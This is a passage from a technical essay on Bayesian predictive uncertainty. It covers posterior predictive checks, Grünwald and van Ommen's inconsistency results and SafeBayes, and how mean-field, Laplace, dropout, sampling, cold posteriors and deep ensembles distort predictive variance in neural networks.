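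Their main example is a study of income and voting in the United States. Their first model let states differ in overall support for Republicans but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that it didn't fit. A model that let the effect of income vary by state fitted better, and showed that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they had to expand the model again to describe ethnic groups. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

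On this view, a posterior is deduced from assumptions, including the prior, and the modeller can test all of them. Even if the model isn't true, its predictive variance can be relied on if the model resembles the source of the data closely enough in the respects that matter for the prediction.

Many Bayesians have rejected checks of this kind. They argue that if the prior expresses what someone believes, the posterior already contains everything relevant, and tests without an alternative hypothesis should not be used. Gelman and Shalizi reply that nobody can write down a prior covering every distribution that might be correct. This seems right to me, and the straight-line example supports it, since nothing in its posterior indicates that the relation is curved.

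Statisticians who accept model checking still disagree about how to do it. Some think posterior predictive checks have too little power to detect a wrong model. Gelman and Shalizi grant that passing a check is evidence for a model only to the extent that a wrong model would probably have failed it. They take this idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who calls such a test severe. One contributor to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) finds it intriguing that Gelman sees his Bayesianism as built on Mayo's approach, since both Mayo and Shalizi have anti-Bayesian preferences.

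A more serious limit is that some errors cannot be detected from the data. If all the readings come from one instrument and share a calibration error, comparing them with simulated readings will not reveal it. Checks on the training data also cannot test the model where there are no data. If the true relation were a straight line up to $x = 1$ and curved beyond that, the fitted line would pass every check, and the predictive standard deviation at $x = 3$ would be 0.10 instead of 0.13.

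## A regression in which the posterior fails to settle on the best model

In the wrong models discussed so far, the posterior usually settled on the best-fitting parameter as data accumulated. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) describes an ordinary regression in which the best model is among the candidates and has substantial prior probability. Yet as data come in, the posterior moves for a long time toward more and more complex models that predict badly.

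### The experiment

In the simplest version, a fair coin flip determines how each observation is generated. On heads, the input $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome $y$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero. On tails, $x$ and $y$ are both exactly 0. About half the data lie at the origin, and the rest scatter around the line $y = 0$.

The candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with Gaussian noise of constant variance. All of them are wrong, because the real noise is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. But the flat line has the right mean at every input. If its noise variance is half that of the scattered points, it is also the best-fitting distribution in KL divergence, and that variance equals its average squared error. The data contain no outliers, and the points at the origin look easy to fit because they lie exactly on the right line.

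After 100 observations, the posterior mean curve was far from zero at most inputs. Ordinary Bayes did well when Grünwald and van Ommen discarded the points at the origin and used only the scattered half, for which the model is correct.

Their main runs replaced the powers of $x$ with 50 independent Gaussian inputs. The outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise of variance 1/20. As before, half the observations had zero for every input and for the outcome. Model $p$ used the first $p$ inputs, so the best model had four inputs, with a noise variance of 1/40.

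The priors were conventional. Given the noise variance $\sigma^2$, each coefficient had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Model $p$ had prior probability proportional to $1/\big((p+2)(\log(p+2))^2\big)$, or about 56% for the model with no inputs and 3% for the one with four. A uniform prior over the models gave indistinguishable results. The first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen's *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), adds that they scaled the prior on the noise variance to its best value, 1/40.

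The results are averages over 30 runs. Up to about 100 observations, ordinary Bayes had about three times the squared error of the best model, averaged over the sample sizes so far. The posterior favoured models with far too many inputs and did not converge on the four-input model until after about 150 observations. It was also overconfident, with squared errors larger than its predictive variance implied.

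In the control run, every observation had Gaussian inputs and noise of variance 1/40, so the model was correct. Ordinary Bayes did very well on squared error, on finding the right number of inputs and on estimating its own accuracy. Raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 made almost no difference, whereas it delayed recovery considerably in the runs where the model was wrong.

### Late recovery and possible inconsistency

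Grünwald and van Ommen also tried Bayesian ridge regression, which uses a single model with all 50 inputs and a Gaussian prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero. The posterior has no simpler model to shift weight away from, but the result was similar. Squared error and overconfidence were bad up to a certain sample size and then improved very slowly.

The posterior recovers in both experiments, as a theorem by De Blasi and Walker (2013) implies it must. The theorem guarantees that the posterior of a wrong model concentrates on the best-fitting distribution if, for any chosen distance, there is a finite set of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within that distance of one of them. This condition holds with 50 or 100 inputs, but not with infinitely many. Grünwald and van Ommen conjecture, but have not proved, that model averaging never recovers in the infinite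 case, which would make it inconsistent in the strict sense.

Two related results make the conjecture plausible. Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that Bayesian inference can keep failing, however much data it gets, in a similar but more artificial classification problem. Known theorems also imply that if one of the finite models is correct, adding infinitely many larger ones does no harm, so the wrong noise assumption must be part of the cause.

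### How a mixture of bad models wins

The failure is surprising because Barron showed in 1998 that, even when the model is wrong, the expected total log loss of the posterior predictive distribution exceeds that of the best-fitting parameter by at most a small amount, which here grows only like $\log n$. For a single Gaussian model with a given noise variance, a lower expected log loss means a lower average squared error, so we would expect good log scores to come with low squared errors.

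But this link holds only for single models. The posterior predictive distribution averages many models, so its variance can change with the input even though each model's noise variance is constant. The points at the origin keep every plausible curve close to zero there, but the curves differ elsewhere. The parameter variance is therefore small at the origin and larger away from it, and can resemble the uneven noise that no single model can represent.

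Suppose a mixture of complex models has a tenth of the best model's variance at the origin and the same variance as the best model elsewhere, but its mean is off by 0.2 away from the origin. The comparison below uses the noise variance from the main runs and treats the predictions as Gaussian.

| | Best single model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive variance at the origin | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Predictive variance elsewhere | 0.025 | 0.025 |
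| Average squared error | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Log loss at the origin | −0.93 | −2.08 |
| Log loss elsewhere | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Average log loss | −0.43 | −0.60 |

The mixture has a better log score than the best single model but almost twice the squared error. Its squared error is also more than three times its average predictive variance of 0.014. Away from the origin, its 95% intervals have 68% coverage, compared with 83% for the best single model. Its small variance at the origin is justified because there is no noise there, but the mixture is overconfident everywhere else.

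Grünwald and van Ommen use the term hypercompression for cases where the posterior predictive distribution has a better total log score on the actual data than the best single model. The name comes from information theory, where log loss is the length of a code for the data. In one of their runs, the lead exceeded 30 units after about 90 observations. If the model and prior were right, the probability of the data under the posterior predictive distribution, divided by their probability under the true parameter, would average at most 1. The chance of a lead of $K$ units or more would then be at most $e^{-K}$, which for 30 units is about one in ten trillion. A modeller who compared the two scores would therefore have strong evidence against the model.

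In the coin example, mixtures can also beat the best single value, but the posterior soon settles on 0.8 because it has only one alternative. The regression has many complex models, and some of them happen to fit any given sample well. A model with enough inputs can pass close to all the scattered points, which lowers its estimated noise variance and makes the points at the origin far more probable. A model with at most 50 inputs can't do this once there are many more than 50 scattered points, and a sample of 100 contains about 50. This is consistent with when the posterior recovers, and with its later recovery when 100 inputs are available.

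Another experiment supports this explanation. When Grünwald and van Ommen fixed the noise variance well above its best value, no mixture could have a small variance at the origin, and ordinary model averaging worked well.

### The likelihood exponent

Their remedy is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$ before applying Bayes' rule:

$$p_\eta(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)^\eta\, p(w)$$

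The power $\eta$ is the likelihood exponent, which many authors call the learning rate. The ordinary posterior has $\eta = 1$, and $\eta = 0$ leaves the prior unchanged. Values above 1 give the data more weight, as in the "cold posteriors" of neural networks. Predictions still average the original distributions $p(y \mid x, w)$, weighted by the new posterior.

In the hand-worked regression, the data contribute 9 to the precision of the slope, and the exponent multiplies that contribution. With $\eta = 0.4$ the precision is 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 instead of 10, so the posterior variance rises from 0.1 to 0.22. The posterior mean falls from 1.8 to 1.57 because the prior counts for relatively more. In the 50-input regression, this extra pull towards zero restrains the complex models.

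Grünwald and van Ommen also explain why a small enough exponent must work eventually. Let $p^*$ be the true density of the data and $w^*$ the best-fitting parameter, and give each parameter the new density

$$p^*(x, y)\left(\frac{p(y \mid x, w)}{p(y \mid x, w^*)}\right)^{\eta}$$

At $w = w^*$ the ratio is 1, so the new density equals the true density and the new model is correct. Ordinary Bayes on this model gives exactly the posterior with exponent $\eta$, because the factors that do not involve $w$ cancel. Writing down the new model requires knowing the true density, but the usual theorems for correct models apply to it.

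The argument holds only if no new density adds up to more than 1. In the coin example, where the true chance of heads is 0.7, the reweighted version of 0.5 gives heads $0.7 \times (0.5/0.8)^\eta$ and tails $0.3 \times (0.5/0.2)^\eta$. These add up to 1.19 when $\eta = 1$, and to no more than 1 when $\eta$ is about 0.26 or less. A smaller exponent slows learning. In theory, the rate of convergence is proportional to $\log n/(n\eta)$, so an exponent of 0.4 needs roughly two and a half times as much data as an exponent of 1 would in a correct model.

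### How SafeBayes chooses the exponent

The largest safe exponent depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm estimates it from the data, in these steps:

1. Choose a list of candidate exponents. The main runs used 25, from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each candidate and each observation $i$, compute the posterior with that exponent from the first $i - 1$ observations.
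3. Work out the log loss of each parameter value on observation $i$, and average these losses over the posterior.
4. Add up the averages over all observations, and choose the exponent with the smallest total. If several tie, choose the largest.

The third step is the important one because it averages the log losses of the individual parameter values. A Bayesian would normally average their predictions first and then take the log loss of the result. Exponents near 1 look best under that score in this experiment, because hypercompression improves their scores. Averaging the separate losses removes the advantage, since no collection of parameter values can have a lower average expected loss than the best one. The total is small only if most of the posterior probability is on parameter values that predict well individually.

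In the polynomial example with 100 observations, SafeBayes chose an exponent of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. In the main runs, it found the four-input model quickly, and its squared error fell from the start. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control run, as expected when half the data carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes performed only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

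A second version of the algorithm scores the single distribution at the posterior mean of the parameters. In ridge regression it had lower squared errors than the first version but was underconfident, while the first version gave better estimates of its own accuracy. Setting the exponent by maximising the probability of the data, the usual way to choose a ridge penalty, failed badly.

McLatchie and colleagues propose scoring the averaged prediction, which would reward the kind of mixture that SafeBayes is designed to prevent. The choice depends on what the prediction is for. Grünwald and van Ommen say that ordinary Bayes is fine for anyone interested only in the log score. Someone who needs an accurate mean and a reliable estimate of its average error has reason to prefer SafeBayes in this regression.

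The exponent that SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the observations, even when that order is meaningless. Grünwald's convergence proof assumes that the ratio between any two models' densities is bounded, which is false for Gaussian regression. The proof also applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far. Grünwald and van Ommen say in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”* that SafeBayes cannot solve some problems caused by wrong models.

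### Whether the example is artificial

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the example to be "evil", and that a modeller would probably notice the problem in practice, because a plot of the data would show half the points in one place. They therefore varied the experiment to see how much the failure depends on its details.

| Change to the main experiment | Result for ordinary Bayes |
|---|---|
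| A quarter of the points at the origin, instead of half | Still fails at first, but errors are smaller and recovery is faster |
| Easy points scattered near the origin, with a fifth of the usual spread | Same failure on a smaller scale |
| True coefficients ten times as large | Finds the best model soon after 50 observations |
| A flatter prior, following published advice | Works well |
| The same flatter prior, with three quarters of the points at the origin | Fails, with errors about 20 times those of the main experiment |

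The failure can occur even when no points lie exactly at the origin, but it requires a strong contrast in noise and effects that are small relative to the noise. Other standard model selection methods, including several forms of cross-validation, also had serious trouble with these data.

There is less evidence from real data. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide in which ordinary Bayes overfitted data on daily temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London, and SafeBayes did substantially better. An earlier test by another student, on several real datasets, slightly favoured ordinary Bayes. But that test used a hybrid of two SafeBayes versions that also did poorly in the artificial experiment, so its result is weak evidence about SafeBayes itself.

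In *Bayesian Inconsistency under Model Misspecification*, De Heide, Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the simplest experiment with sine and cosine waves instead of polynomials, and ordinary Bayes overfitted again. Two of the three also ran the original study, so this isn't an independent replication. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the result to the Bayesian lasso and the horseshoe, whose priors push small coefficients towards zero. Both failed on a toy example and on two real datasets where a smaller exponent worked, although the lasso had succeeded in the original experiment.

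*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) tested SafeBayes and other ways of setting the exponent on linear regressions, including some where the noise depended on the inputs, as it does here. Squared error hardly varied between the methods, and the exponent mainly changed the spread of the posterior. This is compatible with the more dramatic result above, because with a fixed set of inputs and Gaussian noise, the exponent moves the posterior mean only by changing the weight of the prior. That weight has little effect when the data determine every coefficient well, but a large one when 50 coefficients have to be learned from 50 informative observations.

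## What approximating the posterior does to the variance

The posterior can be calculated exactly for the hand-worked regression, but not for a neural network. Getting a predictive variance from a network therefore requires approximating the posterior, and the approximation can make the variance too small or too large even when the model and the prior are right.

### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

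Bayes' rule divides by $p(D)$, which is the integral of $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ over all parameter values. In linear regression with a known noise variance, the logarithm of $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ is quadratic in $w$, so the integral has a formula. A neural network multiplies weights by other weights and passes the results through nonlinear functions, so the integral generally has no formula. Summing over a grid is also impractical, because ten values for each of only 100 weights give $10^{100}$ combinations, and image classifiers have millions of weights. The prediction needs a second integral over the same space.

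However, $p(D \mid w)\,p(w)$ is easy to compute for any single setting of the weights. That is enough to find a setting with high posterior density, or to work out how much more plausible one setting is than another.

Many approximations describe the posterior only around one good setting of the weights. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, studied what this leaves out by using a prior that lets the posterior predictive distribution be computed exactly. They restricted the inner-layer weights to a finite list of settings and gave the final-layer weights a Gaussian prior. For each inner-layer setting, the final layer is then an ordinary Bayesian linear regression, so the posterior predictive distribution is a weighted average of Gaussians.

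With 200,000 randomly drawn candidates, the predictive distribution at a single input often had several separate peaks, because different inner weights fitted the data about equally well but gave different predictions. When the number of observations was close to the width of the final layer, one candidate often dominated. But Fisher and Marzouk then constructed candidates that all fitted equally well, and again found several peaks. A method that describes only one of these candidates leaves out the differences between them, so its variance is too small. Under a continuous prior, other weight settings might fill the gaps between the peaks, but Fisher and Marzouk point out that the variance from a single candidate would still be too small.

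### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions and searches for the member $q$ with the smallest KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D))$ from the posterior. The unknown $p(D)$ only adds a constant to the divergence, so the modeller can ignore it when searching.

In the mean-field version, $q$ treats all the weights as independent, usually with a Gaussian for each. This saves a lot of memory, because a million weights need only a million variances instead of a full covariance matrix with about 500 billion distinct entries.

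Suppose the exact posterior of two weights is Gaussian, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best mean-field approximation $q$ has the right means but gives each weight a variance of only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, the variance it would have under the exact posterior if the other weight were known. The variance is this small because the KL divergence, in the direction used here, heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. The posterior is a long, narrow diagonal ridge, and $q$ can't represent correlation, so it has to be narrow in both weights to stay inside the ridge.

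| | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| Difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.9 |

In a linear model with two features, the mean prediction is the sum of the weights at the input (1, 1) and their difference at (1, −1). Mean-field inference makes the parameter variance a tenth of its correct value at one of these inputs and almost twice its correct value at the other.

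A posterior like this arises when the training data determine the difference of the two weights much better than their sum, for example because the second input was always the negative of the first. The mean-field variance is then too large where the data are. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove a general result for Bayesian linear regression with the same prior variance in every direction. The mean-field parameter variance is never below the exact one when averaged over the training inputs, and never above it when averaged equally over inputs from all directions. The textbook description of mean-field inference as overconfident fits the second average but not the first.

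The two errors are linked because the ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the principal directions of the posterior, is always 1, as it is for 0.1 and 1.9 in the table. A large model can therefore understate the variance slightly in many directions and overstate it enormously in a few. Suppose a model has $P$ weights with prior variance 1, all $P$ inputs are always equal to each other, and the data cut the variance to 0.01 in the one direction they inform, where all the weights change by the same amount. With two weights, the mean-field variance in that direction is 0.02. With 1,024 weights it is 0.91, so the model is almost as uncertain at its own training inputs as if it had seen no data.

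Odgers and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence about neural networks. They trained two small networks on the same one-dimensional data, one with layers 16 units wide and the other with layers 512 units wide. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the 512-unit network had much wider credible intervals where the data lay.

### Laplace approximations

The Laplace approximation treats the weights $\hat w$ of a trained network as the peak of the posterior and centers a Gaussian there (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025, *Walking on the Fiber*). Its covariance is $H^{-1}$, where $H$ is now the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which is the negative log posterior up to a constant. The Gaussian is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep.

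Using $H$ is difficult in large networks. For a million weights, $H$ has $10^{12}$ entries, so users replace it with an approximation that needs less memory and computation. In networks with more weights than the data can determine, $H$ often has directions of zero or negative curvature, for which no valid variance exists. Reichlin and colleagues note that the usual fixes can introduce biases.

The Gaussian can also have the wrong shape. One example is a tiny network with output $w_1 w_2 x$, noise variance 1 and a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each weight. The squared inputs sum to 100, and the least-squares slope is 1. The data determine only the product of the weights, so the posterior lies along the curve $w_1 w_2 \approx 1$. One of its peaks is close to (1, 1). The curve is nearly straight around that peak, and the Gaussian stretches along the tangent line there with a variance of 0.5.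 Farther out, the line leaves the curve. At (1.5, 0.5), which is on the line, the product of the weights is only 0.75.

| | Mean slope | Parameter variance at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| Laplace, with sampled weights | 0.74 | 0.135 |
| Linearized Laplace | 0.99 | 0.010 |

Sampling weights from the Laplace Gaussian makes the variance more than 13 times too large and pulls the mean away from the data. The linearized version keeps the same Gaussian but replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights:

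$$f(x, w) \approx f(x, \hat w) + g(x)^\top (w - \hat w), \qquad \text{parameter variance} = g(x)^\top H^{-1} g(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Moving along the straight line from (1, 1) does not change the tangent model's output, so that direction adds no variance.

A linearized network is a linear regression with the gradients as its inputs, so its variance grows for inputs whose gradients differ from those in training. A wrong noise model also distorts the variance, as in the regressions of the earlier sections, unless the modeller corrects for it. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) compute two variances for a linearized network. One assumes equal noise everywhere, and the other is a sandwich estimate that uses the error at each training point when the model is refitted without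 that point. On California house prices, the equal-noise variance picked out districts far from the training data, while the sandwich variance picked out districts with noisier prices.

Both versions of Laplace describe only one peak of the posterior. This does no harm in the tiny network, because the other peak, near (−1, −1), gives the same predictions. If the peaks give different predictions, as in Fisher and Marzouk's experiments, the linearized variance can be far too small, and this can't be detected from $H$.

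### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero at each training step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed continuing to drop units during prediction, running the network many times on the same input, and using the spread of the outputs as the parameter variance. Nodet and George list this among the popular methods, and it takes almost no work to add to a network that already uses dropout.

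In the hand-worked regression, suppose we drop the single input with probability 0.1 and divide it by 0.9 when we keep it, so that its average stays the same. Training this way gives a slope of 1.8, which happens to equal the exact posterior mean. At prediction time, the model outputs 0 in a tenth of the runs and $2x$ in the rest, so the variance is $0.36x^2$, compared with $0.1x^2$ for the exact posterior.

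With a hundred times as much data and the same least-squares slope, the exact variance would fall to $0.0011x^2$, but the dropout variance would still be $0.36x^2$. The dropout variance depends on the dropout rate and the size of the slope, neither of which measures the amount of evidence. The problem is worse for an input that never varied in training. If a penalty on large weights has driven its slope to zero, dropping that input changes nothing, so dropout adds no variance for that slope even though the data contain no information about it. In a real network, the random effects of many units partly average out. A modeller can also tune the dropout rate until the overall spread matches errors on held-out data, but a single rate can't correct a spread that is too wide at some inputs and too narrow at others.

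### Sampling with Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw weight settings from the posterior itself. The sampler moves through weight space one step at a time, under rules that make its long-run time in each region proportional to that region's posterior probability. These rules use only ratios of posterior densities, so $p(D)$ cancels. Averaging the predictions of the visited settings approximates the posterior predictive distribution.

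Hamiltonian Monte Carlo makes long moves by simulating a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are regions of high posterior density. Each simulated path requires many gradients of the loss, and a final test accepts or rejects the end point to correct for errors in the simulation. Samplers that use less computation calculate each gradient on a small random batch of the data and skip the test, which makes them biased however long they run. Any sampler underestimates the variance if it stops before leaving the region where it started.

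Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) came closer than anyone before them to the exact posterior of a modern neural network. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps over 40,960 images. They kept 240 samples from each of three chains, and the whole run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They offered it as a tool other researchers could use to check methods that need less computation.

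Even this run may not have covered the posterior. A standard check compares the variance of all the chains pooled to the variance within each chain, and a ratio near 1 means a single chain covers about as much as all of them together. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 but very large for some weights, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space while mostly agreeing in their predictions.

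Networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo beat an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks on accuracy and log score, on both images and film reviews, but did worse than ordinary networks on corrupted images. The methods that need less computation also predicted well, but their predictive distributions differed from that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Deep ensembles matched it about as closely as a standard batch-based sampler did, and more closely than mean-field inference did.

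Sampling has since come to need much less computation. Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that it now takes about as much computation as optimisation and should be the main method of Bayesian deep learning. They favour training several networks in the usual way and then starting a chain from each, with the sampling taking about as long as the training. They think samplers can often skip the accept-or-reject test, because too few samples and poor starting points usually cause larger errors than skipping it does. Their evidence from image classification consists of three comparisons.

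| Network | Weights | Images | Compared with | Log score without sampling | Log score with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer | 22 million | Imagenette | Deep ensemble | −0.99 | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Averaging weights along one training run | −0.56 | −0.31 |

Higher is better, so sampling gave the better result each time. For the vision transformer, the gain means the typical probability given to the correct class rose from 0.37 to 0.46. Accuracy stayed at 77%, so the improvement came entirely from better probabilities.

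These three comparisons are limited evidence, and Sommer led the study that produced the first two. The third has the largest gain but the weakest baseline, a single averaged network instead of an ensemble. A fourth comparison, on a language model, gave mixed results. A better log score also doesn't prove that the samples resemble the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues had warned that a crude approximation can do well on benchmarks, and Grünwald and van Ommen's regression experiment showed that a good log score can accompany poor error estimates.

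Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee that a sampler has converged in a large network. They also distrust the usual checks, including comparisons of predictions between chains like the one in the 2021 study, because chains can score well on them by being misleadingly alike. Each prediction also needs a pass through every sampled network, which can take up to 1,000 times as long as using a single network, even when ten processors share the work. Sommer and Rügamer regard compressing the samples as one of the main unsolved problems.

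### Cold posteriors

In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported a result that seemed to count against the whole approach. Their Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way, and improved when they artificially narrowed the posterior. They did this with a temperature $T$ below 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

Researchers call the result a cold posterior. Unlike the likelihood exponent, the power here applies to the prior as well. In the hand-worked regression, a temperature of 0.5 halves the posterior variance to 0.05 and leaves the mean at 1.8. A likelihood exponent of 2 gives nearly the same variance but moves the mean to 1.89, because it gives the prior relatively less weight.

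Aitchison's result implies that cooling shouldn't help if the likelihood and prior are right and the posterior is exact. So at least one of these assumptions must have been wrong, and researchers have made a case against each.

Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior. Nearly everyone uses independent Gaussian priors on the weights for convenience, and few people can say what such a prior implies about the functions a network computes. Izmailov and colleagues found little support for that suspicion. Their results hardly changed over a wide range of prior variances, and on the film reviews three shapes of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

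Others blame the likelihood, which may treat the labels as noisier than they are. Suppose a benchmark includes an image only if three people independently gave it the same label. The data then contain three labels for each image, so the likelihood should use the cube of the label's probability. A modeller who uses the probability uncubed gets a posterior that is too wide, and cooling partly corrects this.

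Data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image, is the explanation for the cold posterior effect with the most direct experimental support. When Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with augmentation switched off, the effect disappeared. Changing the network's normalisation layers made no such difference. With their own sampler, on the film reviews, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and log score of those they tried. They suggest that some cooling may be reasonable with augmentation, since the extra copies provide information that the likelihood doesn't account for.

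Sommer and Rügamer consider the matter largely settled in favour of augmentation and the likelihood, but *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 study which found that the effect depends on the architecture and that augmentation does not explain it for some models.

Approximating the posterior can also cause the cold posterior effect by itself, even with a correct likelihood and prior and no data augmentation. Mean-field inference makes the variance too large near the training data, and cooling shrinks it. In the example with two correlated weights, a temperature of 0.53 lowers the variance of the difference from 0.38 to the exact 0.2. It also lowers the variance of the sum to 0.2, though the exact value is 3.8. Odgers and colleagues found this pattern on real regression datasets where they could compute the exact posterior. Temperatures below 1 matched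 it best on test inputs similar to the training data, while dissimilar inputs needed higher temperatures, often above 1. This can't explain a cold posterior effect in networks whose posterior came from sampling, but it applies to the many networks that use mean-field inference.

These explanations are compatible, but they have different consequences for someone who relies on the variance. If augmentation or overly clean labels are the cause, the uncooled posterior was too wide, and cooling brings it closer to what the data justify. If mean-field inference is the cause, tuning the temperature on familiar test data makes the variance even less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where it was already too small. Van der Vaart and colleagues cite a proof that the temperature has no effect on predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample.

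### Networks trained on simulated datasets

A newer method avoids the posterior over weights. The modeller writes a program that draws a parameter value from the prior and uses it to simulate a dataset and one further outcome. A network takes the dataset as input and learns, over a very large number of these simulations, to predict the further outcome with the lowest log loss. Such networks include prior-fitted networks and neural processes.

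The best possible output for such a network is the posterior predictive distribution. In the coin example from the first section, the program would pick the fair or the bent coin at random, toss it three times, and then toss it once more. Among the simulations that begin with three heads, about 74% continue with a fourth, so a network that minimises log loss learns to output 0.74. It gives this exact Bayesian answer in a single pass, without computing the probability of either coin.

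The approximation error now depends on how well the network learned. If a real dataset is unlike any of the simulations, there is no reason to expect the network to be accurate. The prior matters as much as before, because the modeller chose it by writing the program. The network outputs only the total predictive distribution, so we cannot tell from its answer of 0.74 how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which coin it is.

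### Deep ensembles

The usual way to estimate that missing part is to train several networks from different random starting weights and measure how much they disagree. Such an ensemble is popular because it needs no new software and usually predicts better than a single network. Young proves that in two settings the disagreement need not be related to the parameter uncertainty it is supposed to estimate.

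The first theorem concerns networks trained on simulated datasets. It assumes that the networks can represent the exact posterior predictive distribution, that this distribution uniquely minimises the average log loss, and that enough training brings the networks arbitrarily close to it. All members of the ensemble then converge to the same output, so any reasonable measure of their disagreement goes to zero. The true parameter uncertainty does not change, because it is a property of the problem.

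Young tested this by training ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the hidden-bit problem, where the right prediction is even odds and the mutual information stays at 0.368 nats. As the training budget grew 3,000-fold, the disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035. An ensemble that sampled from the posterior would have kept it at 0.368, because half its members would have predicted a 10% chance and the other half 90%.

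The trained ensemble's total uncertainty is correct, since every member gives even odds, and it is enough to warn a user who looks only at the total. But a user who splits the total into label noise and parameter uncertainty will conclude that the labels are pure noise and that collecting more data is pointless, when a few labels at the unseen input would remove most of the parameter uncertainty.

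An ordinary ensemble can collapse in the same way if a single setting of the weights fits best. In the hand-worked regression, every member that minimises the squared error ends up with a slope of 2, whatever slope it started from. The ensemble's parameter variance is therefore zero, while the exact posterior variance is 0.1.

Young's other theorem covers the opposite situation, in which many weight settings fit the data perfectly. It assumes a linear model with more weights than observations, noise-free outcomes, and training by gradient descent in very small steps from Gaussian starting weights with variance $\alpha^2$. Training changes the weights only in directions that affect the fit to the data, so the trained ensemble members disagree only because their random starting weights differ in the other directions. If the true prior has variance $\tau^2$, the ensemble's variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$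 times the exact variance.

In the earlier regression, where the second input $z$ was always zero in training, each ensemble member would keep its starting slope for $z$. If the prior variance is 1 but the starting slopes have a standard deviation of 0.1, this slope will contribute 0.09 to the ensemble's variance at $z = 3$, compared with 9 in the exact posterior. Young checked the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 observations, and varied the starting scale by a factor of about 300. The measured variances had a median error of 1.9% relative to the formula. They matched the exact Bayesian variance only when the starting scale equaled the prior's.

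This second result is less damaging than the collapse in the first theorem, which leaves nothing to rescale. The factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain, and a modeller could correct the scale by choosing the right starting variance. Most practical ensembles are in neither setting. They consist of nonlinear networks trained on one noisy dataset, often with early stopping, and Young suggests that they fall somewhere between the two.

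There is a serious case for treating ensembles as approximately Bayesian anyway. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that an ensemble averages over several distinct peaks of the posterior, which a Gaussian around one peak cannot do. The 2021 comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo supports their argument, because ensembles came closer to it than mean-field inference did. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) goes further and interprets ensembles as Bayesian inference with a very flexible prior learned from the data. But the same paper reports that Wild and colleagues (2024) concluded from an idealised model of training that ensembles aren't Bayesian unless the members train together with an explicit term that rewards diversity.

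The learned-prior interpretation may explain why ensembles predict well, but it gives little reason to trust their variance. If the modeller can choose any prior and picks the one that makes the data most probable, that prior puts all its probability on the best-fitting parameter values. In the hand-worked regression, that is a slope of 2, so the parameter variance is again zero. The evidence from 2021 is better, but it shows only that, on a few benchmarks, ensembles resembled the sampled posterior more than one weak competitor did.

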